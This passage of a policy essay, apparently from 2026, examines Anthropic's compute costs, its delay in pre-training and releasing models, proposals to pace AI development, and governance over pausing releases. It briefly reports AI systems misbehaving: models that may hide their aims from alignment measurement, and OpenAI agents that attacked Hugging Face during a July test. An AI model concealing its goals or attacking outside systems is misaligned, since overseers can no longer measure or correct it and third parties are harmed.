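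Suppose that without a delay the run rate keeps rising from October's $80 billion by $5 billion a month, as it did in the autumn. In the first delay case, the run rate stays flat for 90 days and then starts growing again. In the second, customers leave for rivals, and the run rate falls steadily to $60 billion over the 90 days before growth resumes. All amounts are in billions of dollars over twelve months.

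| Case | Revenue | Left after costs | Revenue lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 110.0 | +6.8 | – |
| Sales stay flat for 90 days | 96.9 | −6.3 | 13.1 |
| A quarter of sales go to rivals | 79.4 | −23.8 | 30.6 |

Either delay turns a small surplus into a deficit, but the worse case would use only 9 percent of the roughly $264 billion in cash and credit that Anthropic had after its share sale. The loss of a quarter of sales is a guess, and a much better rival model could take more. But the table also assumes that all growth stops without a new model, which is too pessimistic while many customers are still learning to use the current models.

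Anthropic's options for getting out of its contracts would hardly help with a delay this short. Only $4.3 billion of the year's payments fall under contracts that are still conditional or can already be terminated, as Cape Fear Advisors noted, and Anthropic can't stop renting from SpaceX before April.

A halt of several years could exhaust Anthropic's money. If revenue stayed at $80 billion a year while the compute bill rose to its later average of $117 billion, and Anthropic kept every contract, its money would run out around the middle of 2030. Ending contracts would make the money last longer, but revenue would probably not stay at that level for so long if rivals kept improving their models. So Anthropic could delay a model by months under its commitments, but it could not stop growing for good. OpenAI has less room to slow down because it still depends on investors, who might offer less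 during a delay.

### The delay that Anthropic chose

Anthropic slowed down on a small scale when it put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI companies needed to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, though he opposed a general pause.

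The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Parekh adds that the pause will last until the company's classifiers for detecting misuse have improved. More than 100 technical employees are moving from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Customers can still buy the current models, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

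*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, to $98.85, adding roughly $130 billion to the company's value. The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster.

It was an easy test, though. Investors had known from the prospectus for at least eleven days that Anthropic had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to guard against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This was probably the same delay. Starting a training run late also loses no sales until the finished model would have come out, and Anthropic already had one of the two best models on the market. A harder test would be to hold back a finished model while customers were leaving for a better one.

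### Where the pacing proposals act on the loop

Most of the 2026 proposals concern the use of models to help build their successors. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments and labs to be able to slow that work down, an ability that must exist before any particular limit on its pace can be applied.

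Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but said that limits on the pace of progress would need coordination between labs. Some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In November he proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

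The wait does not stop research, because staff can carry on with the older model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, and the work would otherwise outlast the wait, then

days lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1/s)

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 4 times as fast | 11 days | 45 days | 68 days |

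The rule therefore has little effect on a lab while models give only modest help, and a greater effect as they improve, which is when Amodei thinks the danger grows. The lab can still sell the new model during the wait if it is otherwise ready for release, so a lab with large bills could accept this rule far more easily than a ban on releases. Amodei's framework also includes a stronger measure, which would block the training or release of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

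Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal of 30 November also applies to the finished model. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

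Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push labs towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still build a far more dangerous model.

If a rule delayed every lab's next model by 90 days, Anthropic's customers would have no newer model to switch to. In the worked case, Anthropic's loss would fall from $30.6 billion to $13.1 billion. Each lab would still lose growth it had counted on to pay its bills. Labs not covered by the rule would gain. In early December, Moonshot's best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leaders, so a 90-day halt that did not cover Chinese labs could erase nearly all of the leaders' advantage.

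### Too much regulation, or too little

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that a leading company was shaping the rules to suit itself. In October, he had objected more specifically to Anthropic's draft bill, which counted any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier model. Sacks said this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

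He had a point about the threshold. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so at 40 percent of its top speed such a run takes

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

At November's rent of $2.95 an hour, that costs about $20 million, which many start-ups can afford. But a higher threshold that rises over time would exempt them. By Parekh's account, the November framework covers only companies at or near the frontier, so those companies would bear most of its cost.

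Sacks himself thinks labs should slow down voluntarily and ask for nothing in return, with product liability to keep them careful (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that the fears have become "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). A voluntary slowdown brings back the problem of the lab that waits alone. Liability helps only if a lab could pay for the harm it caused, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that labs need both liability and regulation (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

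Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A speed limit on all labs tends to protect whichever lab is ahead, which is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that Anthropic has offered far too little. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but by the formula above they would delay research by only 28 days if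 each new model made research 1.5 times as fast. The 14-day wait is therefore nearly useless for gaining time for safety research, but it may still be worth having as a test of whether a lab can enforce such a rule on its own staff.

### Who can say no

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said it might become less able to measure how well aligned its models are as the models get better at hiding their aims (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain later that a costly delay surprised them, but they don't oblige the company to delay anything.

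Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the filing. He took the filing to mean that, apart from letting evaluators in, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic took several steps on its own, although Amodei described them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic has loosened earlier promises. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but also let it revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. The second version, in October 2024, replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and within a week the ratings group SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that Anthropic was worth more each time it loosened a promise. That is weak evidence that money was the cause,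 because Anthropic's valuation was rising so steadily that it would have been higher at each policy change whatever the reason for the change.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors legal grounds to hold back a profitable model, but they can also decide that the balance favours release.

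The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint directors to Anthropic's board, is meant to ensure that the mission gets enough weight, but its power is limited. Before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz found in the filing that the founders, who hold a special class of share, can overrule the trust if employees side with them. The trust takes control only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Anthropic has no clear procedure for deciding to stop scaling up its models.

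Founder control protects caution only as long as the founders are cautious, but it does shield them from outside shareholders, who may be a stronger source of pressure than the compute bills. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion. That is about 22 times its run-rate revenue, a price that makes sense only if investors expect years of rapid growth.

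OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation controlled by a body that is supposed to protect its mission, in its case a nonprofit foundation. The written terms of its October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are stricter than Anthropic's arrangement. Directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, and a safety committee can halt a release. However, one critic told Fortune that if the structure got in the way of selling shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement.

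Power over releases also comes too late for some dangers. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, before there was any question of releasing the agents. Amodei's proposed law would cover such cases by requiring a risk assessment whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use.

### Signs that the bills decided a release

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Anthropic may face that test, since Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to such targets. If Anthropic released a model shortly before a target date, after less testing than usual and against the advice of its safety staff, there would be obvious reason to suspect that the commitments had influenced the decision. Minutes or messages in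 which managers cited the payments would nearly prove it. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might see such records, but outsiders would learn of them only if the evaluators were free to publish what they found.

Without such records, it would be hard to separate the effects of spending commitments from those of competition. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it faces the same rivals but can pay for compute out of its parent's profits. If it and Anthropic both shortened their testing whenever OpenAI released a strong model, competition would be the more likely cause. If Anthropic did so only when a large payment or a funding target was near, its commitments would be the more likely cause.
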